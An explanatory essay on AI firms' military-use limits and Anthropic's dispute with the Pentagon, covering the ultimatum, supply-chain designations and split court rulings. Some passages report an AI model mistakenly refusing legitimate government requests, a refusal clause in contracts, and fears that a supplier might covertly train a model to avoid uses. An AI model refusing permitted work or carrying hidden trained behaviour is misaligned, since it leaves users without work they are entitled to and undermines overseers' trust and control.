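DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had little to sell when Google bought it in 2014. As part of the deal, its founders secured a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board, but never said who sat on it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group built the models that Google's cloud business sells to companies and governments. This made it unclear which technology the promise covered. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its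 military contracts.

Google's best-known refusal was over Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven used computer vision to pick out vehicles, people and buildings. Google said its software only flagged images for humans to review. Employees who objected thought this made little difference, because finding a target is the first step in striking it. Thousands of them signed a protest letter in 2018, and about a dozen resigned.

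That June Google said it would not renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which the company promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces on things like cybersecurity and training. Google's withdrawal may have slowed Maven for a time, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Palantir became the most important of them, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

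OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then removed those words but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA. OpenAI could enforce the old rule by checking who was buying, but to enforce the new one it has to know what a military customer does with the product. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

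In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, one of the DeepMind founders who had obtained the 2014 promise, co-wrote the explanation, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

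| Company | Limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | No military or intelligence use | From 2014, with no clear end |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | June 2018 to February 2025 |
| OpenAI | No military use at all | Until January 2024 |
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Still in force |

The companies said they made these changes on principle, and they may have meant it, since the war in Ukraine changed many people's views of defence work. But the limits were also becoming more expensive to keep. In 2018 Google gave up one fairly small contract, but by 2025 general-purpose models were the companies' main products, and the Pentagon wanted to use them throughout its organisation.

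### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It also allowed weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human deciding.

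In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

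On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. This made the dispute with Anthropic a matter of general policy, so Michael had less freedom to settle it by making an exception.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened over a military operation that press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's role in it. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in operations. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

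Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

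Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The ban would have covered even a contractor that used Claude to write its advertisements. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

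On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws, but the negotiations continued. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here", two days after writing a memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about who has the authority to limit military use. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws and controls the money, and courts can stop illegal acts, but nobody elected Anthropic. The argument applies even if the two bans are sensible, because another supplier could use the same power to impose limits that Anthropic's supporters would hate.

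Some people who want limits on military AI accept part of this argument. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) calls such terms "reverse regulation" because a private firm is dictating to the government. Gantt objects that private limits are undemocratic and brittle, and that Congress may treat them as a reason not to write stronger ones. Google and OpenAI each removed their limits by editing a web page, which supports the claim that such limits are brittle.

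The second argument is that limits can put lives at risk, because soldiers plan around the tools they have and a model that refuses in the middle of an operation may be worse than no model. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. The court record contains no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and the remark seems to have been an offer to relax the rule. The arrangement would still have been unworkable in combat, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

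The Pentagon also argued that it could not fully check what it was buying. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If testing can't reveal everything a model will do, the customer has to trust the people who trained it. A company that strongly objects to some uses might quietly train the next version to avoid them.

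The Pentagon originally argued, in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth abandoned this claim in court and turned to the risk of hidden changes before delivery. The later claim is more plausible technically, because Anthropic does control training, but it applies to every supplier of a large model. The Pentagon admitted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other suppliers', and treated Anthropic differently because it distrusted the company.

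Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the Pentagon's position more moderately. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of something essential creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does little to justify Hegseth's order that contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic.

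### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Language models make mistakes that their developers don't predict, and the risk is greater when a model acts without supervision. In a hypothetical case, a system that picks the wrong target once in 200 decisions would attack 50 wrong targets over 10,000 decisions. Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of weapons running copies of one model could all make the same mistake on the same day.

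The Pentagon doesn't want weapons that hit the wrong people either, and it tests models itself, so the disagreement is partly about who should judge when a model is ready. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about the conditions in which it would be used and the risks of not using it. Anthropic's argument on weapons will weaken as models become more reliable, and a company that objected only on grounds of reliability would eventually have to concede.

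The objection to mass surveillance is different, because more reliable AI makes surveillance more effective. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, including phone location records. Nobody had time to assemble this data into an account of each person's life, but a model could do it for millions of people, and every step might be legal. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

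No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have let the Pentagon set much of the limit on its own conduct.

Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that his company had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is installed, so enforcing its usage policy could not have caused a weapon to fail in combat.

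However, a refusal trained into the model could do so, and the Pentagon had some reason to worry. Anthropic trains its models to decline certain tasks. The failed requests at the Centers for Disease Control are weak evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the commercial version, but they show that a model can mistakenly refuse a legitimate government user's request.

### Why the two courts could differ

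Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the designations rested on two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other designation rested on an older defence procurement law. Anthropic challenged that designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors in a California trial court. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

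| | Defence procurement law, enacted in 2011 | Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful |

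Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She held that the older law covers covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, including telling Congress which milder measures it had considered. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

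The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motive was irrelevant under the 2018 act. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law because that law, unlike the 2018 act, requires a bad motive.

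The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals and on the argument over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Lin had found much the same incidents trivial, but she was asking whether they suggested sabotage. The appeals court asked only whether it was reasonable to fear that Claude might not do what the Pentagon wanted.

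Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises her argument that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should mean something similar. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

The majority's reading has some support in the text, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But it is hard to see what limits that reading. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying also has the power to deny the government a service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. Congress may have wanted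 to give officials that much power, but it would be strange to do so in a list that begins with sabotage.

The courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the constitution. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had accepted the two bans for years and threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to do business with Anthropic during the company's years of advocacy for AI safety.

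These findings are partly compatible because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered the public attacks and the order to contractors, which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to stop buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit considered only the procurement decision. But Lin also applied her finding to the other designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day after the same dispute. He could have had different motives for the two documents, though that seems unlikely.

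Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to reply before the government acted, since the government had shown no emergency. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to reply afterwards was enough when national security required speed. War with Iran began within days of the dispute, which supports the claim of urgency, but the Pentagon had also given itself six months to stop using Claude, which weakens it.

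The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Even within the Pentagon's supply chain, the exclusion's reach was still unclear in October. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

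On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The court had not ruled by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Such requests usually fail, but a split panel and a conflicting ruling in California make this one more likely to succeed.

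### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of the American military. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and by May 2026 xAI, Google and six other firms had agreements covering classified work.

When one supplier refuses an army, the army loses only the difference between that supplier's product and the next best one. The leading American AI companies are so close in capability that this difference is usually small and doesn't last. Anthropic had slightly more leverage than this suggests, because it was the first company to put a leading model on classified networks and the Pentagon had built Claude into its work. Officials also found it hard to ignore Anthropic's newer models. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said that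 the National Security Agency had begun using it.

Nobody outside the classified programmes can say whether the refusal prevented either of the two uses. It probably prevented some such uses of Claude, although Anthropic had no way to check. Whether another company's model is now used for the same work depends on the other contracts and on what the Pentagon chooses to do.

Some of those contracts became public in September 2026, when The Intercept published documents. The documents included the phrase "minimal refusal rates", which suggests that the Pentagon was trying to limit trained refusals as well as usage policies. OpenAI denied that the phrase was in the text it had signed, so it may come from a draft. It is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI accepted.

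Even a signed clause of this kind would let the supplier block some uses entirely. Suppose it allowed a model to refuse 1% of requests, and one request in 1,000 involved surveillance the supplier objected to. The model could refuse every one of those requests and still be far below the limit, with room for nine mistaken refusals for every justified one. A low limit would protect soldiers from a model that refuses too often, but the Pentagon would need a separate term, such as "all lawful uses", to make the supplier permit everything.

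OpenAI said its deal included safeguards. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion is not strong evidence. According to a partial transcript quoted by Techdirt, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that month that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Altman was speaking about particular operations, over which Anthropic also claimed no say, so the two companies may differ less on this point than they appear to.

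Anthropic lost its agreement with the Pentagon because of the refusal. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stood. But the D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.02% of that figure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an earlier order in the case, in which the court mentioned evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing.

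A smaller company might not have survived the same treatment. Henderson described the choice facing the next contractor as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the ruling stands, suppliers have a strong reason to give in early and in private. Training a model to refuse requests has become especially risky, because the majority treated such refusals as the manipulation that made Anthropic a danger. A usage policy is easier to defend under that reasoning, but a supplier can't enforce one on a classified network. Anthropic's stand may therefore have made it harder for other companies to set limits.

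The terms on which armies use AI are normally confidential, but the lawsuits put the emails, the ultimatum and the Pentagon's reasoning on the public record. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Google's employees had used public pressure in 2018 to get a weapons pledge from their own company, whereas the employees who filed briefs in 2026 worked for two Pentagon suppliers and were defending a competitor's right to refuse.

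A joint refusal by all the leading companies would have more effect, but it would have the same weakness as Szilard's pact in 1939, because a single supplier that agreed to sell would defeat it. Competitors who agree among themselves not to serve a customer may also break antitrust law. A statute would avoid both problems by binding the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It could also answer the Pentagon's argument about authority, since elected legislators would set the limit. By the autumn of 2026 the Senate was considering a narrower bill, on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.
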